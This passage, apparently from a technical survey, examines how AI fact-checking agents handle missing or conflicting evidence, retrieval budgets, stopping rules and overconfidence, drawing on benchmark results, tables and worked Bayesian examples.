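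Abstaining whenever the rater labels the context insufficient would throw away many of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the rater's label with the model's estimate of its own accuracy, and abstained when the combined score was low. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by up to 2% to 10%. For a fact-checker, though, a correct verdict from memory may not be enough, since readers can't check it against the evidence.

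### Do current models abstain when they should?

Retrieved text can make a model more willing to answer. In one of Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this change is desirable, since the text often contained the answer, but the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where it didn't.

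*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that lack a known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

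The fixed-evidence experiment of Pavlíček and colleagues shows the opposite fault in more recent models. Four judges read the reference evidence for the 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages for other claims. They labelled this many claims correctly:

| Judge | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | NEI (45) | Conflicting (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
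| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

Nemotron abstained on most claims of every kind, which is the only reason it looks best on NEI claims. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered NEI on 151 claims and was right on 38, or 25%. The smaller Qwen model answered NEI on 93 and was right on 33, or 35%. All four models are mid-sized open models that ran with their reasoning switched off, so these results may not apply to the strongest systems.

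The smaller Qwen model abstained too often here and too rarely when it searched all of Wikipedia. So how often a model abstains depends heavily on the evidence it has. A test has to include both sufficient evidence and evidence that falls just short to show whether the model can tell them apart.

### Near-zero scores in the shared tasks

In the 2025 AVeriTeC shared task, a system got credit for a correct verdict only if its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, no system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Average scores for these labels were 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.22 for supported claims and 0.28 for refuted ones. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, a 2026 report on a related competition, also reports scores close to zero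 for both labels.

Part of the explanation is that the labels are rare. Only 42 of the 1,000 test claims (4.2%) had the label "not enough evidence", and 17 (1.7%) had the label for conflict. Some teams left these labels out of their systems' predictions, which could lose them at most 5.9% of the total. One team assigned the labels using only a measure of how similar the retrieved passages were in meaning, and scored zero on both.

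Under the scoring rule, a system could also recognise a gap and still get no credit because its evidence didn't match the annotators'. The human evaluation avoids this problem because the evaluators labelled each claim using the evidence the system had retrieved. Where they found that evidence insufficient, the systems agreed only 24% of the time, answering "refuted" in 41% of cases and "supported" in 30%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 37 cases, but they suggest that the systems did overlook gaps, as well as being penalised for retrieving different evidence.

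### When sources conflict

Schlichtkrull and colleagues use AVeriTeC's label for conflict both when sources disagree and when a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. An example of the second is the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but they rose again in 2018. Every source could be right here, so a fact-checker would need the missing context, and comparing the sources' reliability wouldn't help. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, the 2024 report on the first competition, contains narrower instructions for evaluators, who were to choose this label if a claim had both supporting and refuting evidence.

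When sources contradict each other, a reader may be able to settle the claim if they know which one to trust. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football over comments by the French president. The search results included a BBC page and a Mehr News Agency page that took opposite sides, and a media-rating site lists Mehr as untrustworthy.

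To study conflicting evidence, Ge and colleagues took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results for it. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. Standard methods of answering from retrieved text were vulnerable to these conflicts. For example, a majority vote over passages fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones.

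Ge and colleagues improved the results by adding information about each source's credibility. They tried removing unreliable sources before ranking the passages, ranking reliable sources higher, and describing each source to the model that writes the answer. These methods need a dependable source of ratings, though. The media-rating site had flagged some of the misleading sources as unreliable, and the human annotators had considered 69.8% of those trustworthy.

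The dataset can't show whether a system recognises a conflict that nobody can resolve, because every question in it has a definite answer. That answer is "no" for 236 of the 287 confirmed conflicts, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time. Ge and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives equal weight to both answers.

### When finding nothing means that a claim is false

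An agent that finds no support for a claim may conclude that the claim is false. *LLMpedia*, a 2026 project on encyclopedias written by language models, uses a checking prompt that forbids this. The judge may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the judge must answer "insufficient". Without such a rule, a judge treats missing evidence as contradiction and labels too many claims false.

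The rule is a sensible default for a judge that doesn't know how thorough the search was, but it is too strict as a general principle. If a person isn't on a complete list of Nobel laureates in physics, that person hasn't won the prize, even though the list contains no sentence to that effect. A thorough search that finds nothing can also be evidence that a claim is false, if a true claim would almost certainly have left a record that the search would find. This condition holds for a president's resignation, which every newspaper would report, but not for what a mayor ate for breakfast, which usually goes unrecorded.

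Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search should count. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and let $m$ be the probability that the search finds nothing even though the claim is true. Assuming that the search always finds nothing if the claim is false, the probability that the claim is true after a failed search is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 50%. If the search would miss the evidence for a true claim 5% of the time ($m$ = 5%), finding nothing lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 5%. If $m$ is 70%, the probability falls only to 41%. I chose these values because the full set of queries failed to produce complete evidence for 5% of the 20 AVeriTeC claims, and searching the claim's own wording failed for 70%. These rates are only a rough guide to $m$, since a search that doesn't find complete evidence may still find some,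 but they suggest that finding nothing in one search on a claim's wording is a poor reason to call the claim false.

Benchmarks can reward agents for answering "refuted" when they have found no evidence. In the 2025 shared task, 71.9% of the claims were refuted, and Akhtar and colleagues note that systems which favoured that verdict had an advantage as long as their evidence was adequate. HOVER uses a single "not supported" label for refuted claims and claims with not enough information, so if a test treats this label as "refuted", an agent gets credit for answering "refuted" after finding nothing.

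FIRE and WKGFC must answer true or false. Suppose such an agent finds no evidence on 100 claims, half of them true, and calls them all false. It gets the 50 false claims right and the 50 true claims wrong. An analysis of wrong verdicts would count at most 50 cases of insufficient evidence and leave out the 50 correct verdicts that also had no evidence behind them.

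## Exhausted retrieval budgets

An exhausted-budget error is a wrong verdict that an agent gives because its retrieval budget stopped it from searching further. To identify one, a researcher has to see what the agent tried to do after its last permitted search.

### How a run can end

| Ending | What the trajectory shows | Exhausted-budget error if the verdict is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced verdict | After its last permitted search, the agent asks for another and has to answer instead | Yes |
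| Voluntary stop at the limit | After its last permitted search, the agent chooses to answer | No |
| Voluntary stop before the limit | The agent answers with searches left | No |
| Repeated queries | The program ends the run because recent queries or results are nearly identical | No, because the budget isn't spent |
| Crash | The run ends without a verdict, for example because a tool fails | No |

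FIRE doesn't distinguish a verdict forced by the search limit from one the model would have given voluntarily, because at the limit it switches to its final prompt without checking whether the model would now answer anyway. The test system in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) has the same problem because it removes the search tool at the limit. A developer could fix this by running the ordinary prompt once more after the last search, recording whether the model produces an answer or another search query, and only then forcing a verdict.

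Crashes can also look like exhausted budgets. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave six agents hard questions that take many searches. They capped each run at 128 turns and 150 minutes and did not force an answer at the cap. The share of runs that ended without an answer ranged from 0.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 38.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. Most of Tongyi DeepResearch's unfinished runs had filled the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. If the system had demanded an answer just before the window filled, those runs would have ended in forced verdicts.

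### Repeated queries

FIRE can end a search early when its queries or results repeat. Xie and colleagues tested this on 631 claims from a dataset of language model responses, stopping the search after two, three or four similar items in a row. They also tested a "diversity prompt", which asked the model for more varied queries once they became similar. A small model scored the similarity of consecutive texts, with a threshold of 0.9.

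| Similar items in a row before the search ends | Diversity prompt | Search cost | F1, true claims | F1, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early termination | No | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 2 | No | $0.29 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Yes | $0.29 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 3 | No | $0.36 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Yes | $0.36 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 4 | No | $0.39 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Yes | $0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

F1 combines the share of the system's "true" or "false" verdicts that were right with the share of the true or false claims it found. Ending the search after two similar items cut the number of searches by a third, from roughly 420 to 280, with no loss of accuracy. The diversity prompt did not reduce searches further and mostly lowered the scores slightly.

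Early termination also moves some wrong verdicts out of the exhausted-budget class, because it stops runs that would otherwise repeat themselves until they reached the limit.

### Steps, tokens, money and time

Most agents have a limit on steps, but a step isn't the same amount of work in every agent. In FIRE, it is one web search. WKGFC can make 20 language model calls while building its initial graph, before it decides on its next action. The agent that Pavlíček and colleagues tested is limited to 12 decisions, six searches and three rerankings of the results. Some agents also send several queries in one turn. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, gpt-oss-120b sent 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took three times as many turns, 31.8 on average against 10.6. A limit of 20 turns would therefore cut off a typical gpt-oss run but not a typical GLM run.

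A token budget limits how much text a model processes, counted in words or pieces of words. McCleary and Ghawaly varied the limit on the text that models wrote but left searches unlimited. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine several facts, GPT-4.1-mini answered 57.6% correctly with 4,000 tokens and 80.5% with 16,000. The same increase made no difference on 2WikiMultihopQA, another such set. McCleary and Ghawaly suggest that combining the facts takes more work in HotpotQA, while the main difficulty in 2WikiMultihopQA is finding them.

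A money budget covers both searching and thinking, and the price of the model determines which of them it mainly limits. When Xie and colleagues ran FIRE on the 631 claims with GPT-4o-mini, searches made up 70% of the total cost of $0.63. With o1-preview, a much more expensive model, they made up about 0.5% of $146. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, define the total cost as

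$$C = C_{\text{token}} + \sum_i c_i P_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$ and $P_i$ is the price of one call. They used this cost only to compare finished runs. The budget itself was a number of tool calls, because it is hard to predict how many tokens a task with many steps will need.

An agent can finish sooner and still use more tokens. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) adds a checker that ends an agent's search once the agent has found the necessary evidence. On 100 questions, this cut the average time from 47.4 seconds to 30.9. But the checker read so much text that total token use rose by about 5,000 to 8,500 per question in their experiments. Time also depends on how busy the servers are, so a run that finishes on one day could exceed its time limit on another.

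### A worked example with three passages

Sequential testing shows how the limit and the stopping rule together determine the number of exhausted-budget errors. The tester looks at one observation at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) credits Wald with pioneering the method for quality control. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) uses it with language models, querying them until the probability of one of two answers reaches a set level.

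Suppose that an agent initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. Each passage it retrieves points towards the correct verdict with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the agent may retrieve three. If the passages for one verdict outnumber those for the other by $d$, Bayes' rule gives the leading verdict a probability of

$$\frac{0.7^d}{0.7^d + 0.3^d}.$$

The probability that the leading verdict is correct is 70% with a lead of one passage, 84.5% with two and 92.7% with three. The agent stops when this probability reaches its threshold. If it runs out of passages first, it has to give the leading verdict.

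With a threshold of 0.9, the agent stops voluntarily only if all three passages agree. The probability that all three point the wrong way is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. The probability that exactly two do is $3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^2$, or 18.9%, and the agent then gives a wrong forced verdict. The total error rate is 21.6%, and 87.5% of these errors are exhausted-budget errors.

With a threshold of 0.8, two agreeing passages are enough for a verdict. The first two passages both point the wrong way for 9% of claims. If they disagree, the agent retrieves a third, which exhausts its budget and leaves one side ahead by only one passage. The agent must then give a verdict anyway, and these forced verdicts are wrong for 12.6% of all claims. The total error is again 21.6%, but exhausted-budget errors make up only 58.3% of it.

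| Threshold | Lead needed | Wrong voluntary verdicts | Wrong forced verdicts | Total error | Exhausted-budget share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 9.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 58.3% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 87.5% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 100% |

The agent reaches the same verdict on every claim at all three thresholds, because two agreeing passages already decide the majority of three. The threshold affects only the class sizes. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce retrieval from 3 passages per claim to 2.42 and exhausted-budget errors by a third, but would not make the agent more accurate.

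The threshold starts to affect accuracy when the limit is higher. With no limit at all, the agent always reaches the lead it needs, and its error is one minus the probability at that lead:

| Threshold | Error without a limit | Average number of passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.3% | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | 3.3% | 9.3 |

A high threshold is therefore useful only if the limit lets the agent reach it. These figures also hold only if every passage is new evidence. If several web pages copy the same source, further retrieval may make the agent more confident without making it more accurate.

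### Forced verdict, abstention or a person

In the example with a threshold of 0.9, 63% of claims reach the limit undecided, and forced verdicts on them are right 70% of the time. Abstaining on all of them would reduce wrong verdicts from 21.6% of all claims to 2.7%, but would also lose correct verdicts on 44.1%. Passing the undecided claims to a person avoids this loss, but that person must review 63% of all claims. If the reviewer is always right, this is worthwhile whenever a review costs less than 30% of what a wrong verdict would cost.

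Abstaining when evidence is missing can leave an agent answering very few questions. Roh and Han's agent answered 10.9% of questions correctly when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 39.1% on the questions where their checker found evidence for every necessary fact, but only 6.4% of questions met that condition.

An agent at its limit could also report the part of a claim that it has established. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a system that does this when checking records, such as reports of software vulnerabilities, against an organisation's requirements. Before checking begins, PRIME fixes which combinations of checks justify each conclusion. When checking ends, it reports the strongest conclusion that the completed checks justify, or abstains. On 480 tasks, an agent that could see the requirements but didn't have to follow them reported unjustified conclusions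 26.7% of the time, and PRIME never did. A fact-checker built this way could report that the Veldra Library opened in 1911 and that it found no opening date for the town hall.

### What an exhausted budget reveals

An agent can run out of steps because the evidence is absent, its queries are poor, its threshold for stopping is too high, or its limit is too low. The trajectory looks much the same in each case, so finding the cause usually takes a further test:

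| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The evidence is absent | A thorough search of the same source, by someone who knows the answer, finds nothing |
| The queries are poor | Better queries find the evidence within the same limit |
| The threshold is too high | The agent had sufficient evidence before the limit, and a judge that reads this evidence gives the right verdict |
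| The limit is too low | The same agent, allowed to continue, finds the evidence and corrects its verdict |

The number of searches is a poor guide to why a run failed. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, correct runs averaged 6.19 web searches and incorrect runs 6.59. In many failed runs, the agent adopted a wrong hypothesis early and then searched for support for it. A higher search limit wouldn't help much in those runs, because the agent never looks for evidence against its hypothesis.

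Liu and Zhu could examine the cause more directly, because people had marked which documents contained enough information to answer each question. Runs that found useful documents mostly found them early, while incorrect runs kept searching for much longer without finding the remaining ones. The published percentages imply that about six in ten of Tongyi DeepResearch's unfinished runs, and seven in ten of Kimi K2.6's, had retrieved none of the documents that contained the answer. These documents were in the collection, so missing evidence can't explain the failures. The other unfinished runs had retrieved at least one of these documents but still had not answered.

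*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that search for scientific papers. About two-thirds of the relevant papers an agent saw appeared in its first search, and about half of all relevant papers never appeared in any search. When follow-up searches add so little, writing better queries is more promising than running more of them.

In Roh and Han's main experiment, the model's threshold for stopping was a more likely cause of exhausted budgets. They gave two versions of an agent the same limit of eight search rounds and a small pool of text that always contained the evidence. The 3-billion-parameter version reached the limit on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter version on at most 0.5%. The questions and the pool were the same, so the difference came from how readily each model stopped. (The smaller model averaged fewer than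 six rounds, but the average would be more than six if that many runs had used all eight, so the log may have counted steps that weren't searches.) The larger model often stopped too early, answering 51% to 79% of questions before the checker had found evidence for every necessary fact. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one would nearly eliminate exhausted budgets, but some of the errors would reappear as answers given too soon.

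A budget that covers the shortest successful search can still be too small, because the agent doesn't know in advance which search will succeed. In one of Khosravi and Huo's examples, two checks would justify the correct conclusion. PRIME tries to establish a stronger conclusion first, so it needs five checks and runs out if its budget is three or four. When the location of all the evidence is known, PRIME can calculate a sufficient budget in advance by counting the checks it might need, but an agent that searches the open web can't.

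### Do larger budgets help?

Researchers have mostly varied the budgets of agents that answer questions, and the results may not apply to agents that check claims. An agent that is forced to guess usually gets a question wrong, but it often guesses correctly when it only has to choose between two verdicts. Benchmark questions also have answers that an agent can find. A "not enough information" (NEI) claim lacks the evidence to settle it, so an agent that searches until it is confident may use up its whole budget, however large.

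McCleary and Ghawaly tested six models on about 500 questions from each of three datasets. They allowed one, two, three or unlimited searches, with a limit of 16,000 written tokens, and showed the model its remaining budget at each step. They conclude that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off. Averaging their results over the six models gives these percentages of correct answers:

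| Dataset | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 67.5 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| HotpotQA | 56.1 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4 | 24.9 | 28.5 | 34.4 |

The plateau is clear only on HotpotQA, where three of the six models did worse with unlimited searches than with a limit of three. On the other two datasets, removing the limit still added about five points on average, and much more for some models. DeepSeek V3 rose from 71% to 86% on TriviaQA, although most TriviaQA questions require only one fact. Three searches is therefore a reasonable starting point for similar tasks, but more searches can still help on some of them.

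Additional searches also brought diminishing returns in a test on 200 HotpotQA questions. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) reports accuracy of 18.5% with no searches, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four.

Harder questions need more searches. Liu and Zhu estimate that a cap of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and a cap of 40 would preserve 97% to nearly 100%. These are upper bounds, because they assume that an agent forced to stop early would give the same answer. Agents that searched more were not necessarily more accurate. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b was the least accurate, at 38.0%, with a median of 33.

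A higher limit has little effect if the agent stops before reaching it. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a search tool and a page-reading tool, with a limit of 10, 30 or 100 calls to each. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web questions, its accuracy was 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6%, respectively. With the limit at 100, it made only 14 searches on average. When they showed the agent how much of its budget remained, its accuracy rose to 12.8% with a limit of 10 and 14.6% with a limit of 100.

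### Needless searches, missing searches and learned stopping

A budget can run out because the agent wasted part of it. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined two models trained to search, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, on four sets of questions that each require several facts. To find needless searches, they asked each model to answer its own search queries from memory and the preceding text. R1-Searcher could do so for 20.2% of its searches and Search-R1 for 27.7%. They also checked the steps where the models did not search, and found errors in 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's. Not all of these errors mean that the model should have searched, since it can also reason badly from facts it has. Some of the searches counted as needless would still be useful in fact-checking, where readers need a source.

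Wu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide better when to search. The training rewarded a correct answer only if the model had also been confident in its search queries, meaning that it assigned high probabilities to their words. The rate of needless searches fell from 21.1% with ordinary training to 19.9%, and the rate of errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

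Training can also teach a model to adapt to its budget. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with limits of one to five searches. Early in training, the models received their remaining budget at every step. Later, they received only the total at the start. The reward favoured correct answers that used fewer searches, but less strongly on questions the model often got wrong. With a limit of five, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on seven question sets, against 40.3% for the best competing method. On one of these sets, its accuracy rose from about 40% to 42% when the limit increased from five to eight, beyond the range used in training, while Search-R1, a competing method, levelled off at around 37%.

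Other researchers leave the agent as it is and train a separate component to decide when it should stop searching. In Luo's experiment on the 200 questions, 27.3% of Search-R1's searches came when it could already have answered correctly, and perfect stopping would have removed a quarter of all searches without losing a correct answer. Luo trained a small model to recognise when the agent could already answer correctly and tested it on 800 other questions. The model removed only 3.7% of the searches, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped the agent early 69 times, and in 27 of these cases the agent could not yet answer correctly.

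Learning when to stop is difficult because one premature stop ends the search, even if the model would have judged every later point correctly. In one of Luo's preliminary tests, training made a model that judges when to stop better at ranking possible stopping points, but accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5% because it stopped too readily. Training it to also list the missing information raised accuracy to 35.5%.

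*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule based on whether recent searches were useful. During training, the rule prompts the model to stop if several results in a row add little, and to search once more if it tries to stop while the results are still useful.

Roh and Han test whether the evidence is complete. Their method starts with a list of the facts that a question requires, and a checker compares each fact with every retrieved sentence. The search ends only when the checker has matched every fact. When the list came from the benchmark's annotations, this method removed 20% to 45% of the smaller agent's search rounds with little change in accuracy. When a model wrote the list from the question alone, as it would have to in practice, the method removed 2% to 18%.

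The same test can also identify when an agent should keep searching. The larger agent had stopped without complete evidence on 511 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions and had answered 16.2% of these correctly. When Roh and Han made it search until the checker found the evidence complete or it had used all eight rounds, it answered 32.3% correctly. Making it use all eight rounds every time gave 31.1%, so searching after the evidence was complete did not help.

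## Overconfidence and verdicts given too early

Most of WKGFC's errors on FEVER were overconfidence errors, meaning wrong verdicts the agent gave based on the initial evidence. Other researchers call an agent overconfident if it overestimates its probability of being right, or if it concludes more than its evidence supports. An agent can have any of these faults without the others, so fixing one may not fix the others.

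### Three meanings of overconfidence

An overconfidence error depends only on what the agent did and whether its verdict was right, not on how sure it was.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy. If an agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 verdicts and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. A single wrong verdict at 90% is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated agent also gets one in ten of those verdicts wrong.

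A conclusion is premature if the agent's own checks don't establish it. Khosravi and Huo count premature conclusions separately from false ones, because an agent can reach a true conclusion without doing enough to justify it.

Take again the false claim that the Veldra Library, which opened in 1911, is older than the Veldra Town Hall, which opened in 1898. Here are four ways an agent might handle it:

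| What the agent does | Overconfidence error? | Miscalibrated? | Premature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers both years and answers "refuted" at 95% without searching | No, the verdict is right | Not if 95% of such verdicts are right | Yes, it has no evidence |
| Has both years in its initial evidence, misreads them and answers "supported" at 90% | Yes | Only if fewer than 90% of such verdicts are right | Depends on who reads the evidence |
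| Searches six times, finds only the town hall's renovation year and answers "supported" at 99% | No, it kept searching | Yes, unless 99% of such verdicts are right | Yes |
| Finds only the library's year and answers "supported" at 55% without searching further | Yes | Not if 55% of such verdicts are right | Yes |

The agent that searched six times has the most misplaced certainty of the four, yet it is one of the two that made no overconfidence error. The agent that misread its evidence did make that error, but another search wouldn't have helped because it already had both years. The agent that answered at 55% may have had no better option. If it can only label claims true or false, it has to guess, and its low confidence accurately reflects that.

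Whether the agent that misread the years gave its verdict too early depends on whether the standard is the evidence itself or the agent's record of it. A person reading the evidence would see that it contradicts the verdict. But if the agent has recorded that the library opened first, the verdict follows from that record.

### Calibration error, Brier score, coverage and risk

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of miscalibration. A researcher groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $n$ verdicts, with average confidence $p_b$ and accuracy $a_b$, the error is

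$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b - p_b|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each verdict and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose an agent gives ten verdicts. It states 90% confidence in five of them and gets four right, and 60% in the other five and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, which average to a calibration error of 0.15. The squared differences add up to 0.85 for the first five verdicts and 1.40 for the others, so the Brier score is 0.225.

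If the agent instead stated 60% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, because it is right on six of the ten claims. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that any system that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts to trust. The Brier score does penalize this, rising slightly to 0.24.

Confidence is most useful when an agent can abstain. Coverage is the share of claims on which it gives a verdict, and risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If the agent in the example answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 40%. If it abstains when its confidence is below 90%, coverage falls to 50% and risk to 20%. An agent that states 60% confidence every time can't lower its risk this way, since any threshold either keeps all of its verdicts or removes them all.

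### What happened when FIRE had to search

Xie and colleagues noticed in early tests that FIRE's model was sometimes confident without good reason. They tried three ways of preventing this, using GPT-4o-mini on their development set of 631 claims. They required at least one search, required at least two, or told the model to be less strict and avoid overconfidence.

| Setting | Search cost | F1, true claims | F1, false claims |
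|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FIRE | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| At least one search | $0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| At least two searches | $0.87 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Prompt against overconfidence | $0.42 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Requiring searches roughly doubled their cost and didn't improve either score. Based on the published recall figures, FIRE with one required search caught about 6 more of the 159 false claims but wrongly rejected about 14 more of the 472 true ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the extra searches brought in noise. The model may also have answered "false" when it found no support, since it could not answer "not enough information" (NEI).

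The result for two searches is hard to interpret. At about $0.00105 per search, two searches for each of 631 claims should have cost at least $1.33, but the reported $0.87 would pay for only about 830 searches. Either many claims did not get their second search or the price was lower than stated.

Requiring extra searches for every claim also uses most of them on claims the model already had right. Roh and Han had more success forcing an agent to continue only when a checker found its evidence incomplete, which roughly doubled accuracy on those questions. FIRE's result is therefore evidence against requiring extra searches for every claim, but not against searching more on well-chosen claims.

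### How accurate are answers from memory?

Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE with no search tool at all on the 559 claims they used to compare systems. These are the F1 scores on false claims:

| Dataset | GPT-4o, with search | GPT-4o, no search | GPT-4o-mini, with search | GPT-4o-mini, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| FELM-WK | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
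| BingCheck | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o needed the search tool on only one of the three datasets, while the smaller model did worse without it on all three. Xie and colleagues infer that FELM-WK and BingCheck contain mostly common knowledge, so a model can answer from memory on them with little risk.

Models' memory is much less reliable for facts that change. For *Look It Up* (2025, since updated with tests from August 2026), Kale wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. Four OpenAI and Anthropic models could search up to twice but did not have to. Each answered between 6% and 12.5% of the questions without searching (23 questions for GPT-5), and all of those answers were wrong.

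On 783 questions about older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 94.3% of the time when it answered without searching, 85.7% after one search and 65.2% after two. The searches may not have caused the decline, since the model probably searched more on questions it found difficult. But the comparison shows how often an early answer was right, which the error table for WKGFC does not. For GPT-5-mini, stopping early was usually a good decision on older facts but always a bad one on facts that had changed.

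### Written reasoning makes a model readier to answer

FIRE normally has the model write out its reasoning before it answers or asks for a search. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to leave the reasoning out, it answered from memory much less often. On BingCheck, it had judged most claims without a search, but it now searched at least once for most of them. Over all 559 claims, its search costs rose from $0.20 to $0.59. GPT-4o's search costs rose much less, from $0.60 to $0.68.

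Xie and colleagues conclude that writing out the reasoning makes the model more confident. The added confidence may be justified, because reasoning can also help a model find the right answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o-mini made about three times as many searches, yet its F1 on false claims fell from 0.70 to 0.62 on BingCheck, barely changed on FacTool-QA and rose from 0.53 to 0.57 on FELM-WK. The extra confidence therefore seems to have done little harm overall, but this remains uncertain because the model also had to judge the evidence without written reasoning.

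### Does searching inflate stated confidence?

An agent that searches before answering may become more certain whether or not it has found anything useful. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They compared the model without tools, the same model with a prompt to use a tool, and a version trained to use it. To make the comparison fair, they looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong, and averaged the confidence each version stated in its wrong answers:

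| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 mathematics, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback from each tool. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and the results tend to share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may then become more confident simply because it has searched. However, the study tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter.

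Committing to an action may also make agents overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three prompting methods it tested. It suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify the choice instead of criticising it. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking answers by reliability, but not as probabilities.

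The evidence on larger models is mixed. Kale found that access to search raised the accuracy of all four models on the older facts, but raised their calibration errors by 0.07 to 0.17. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6% and its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.27. Kale concludes that search made the models systematically overconfident.

The published figures don't support that conclusion. A model that is right 84.6% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 15.4 points on average, because it can't be more than 100% confident. If the calibration error of 0.27 covers all 783 questions, at least 11.6 of the 27 points must come from confidence that was too low. The other three models also have calibration errors larger than overconfidence alone could produce. Search may well have made the models' stated confidence less informative, but it is unclear whether they were overconfident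 or underconfident overall.

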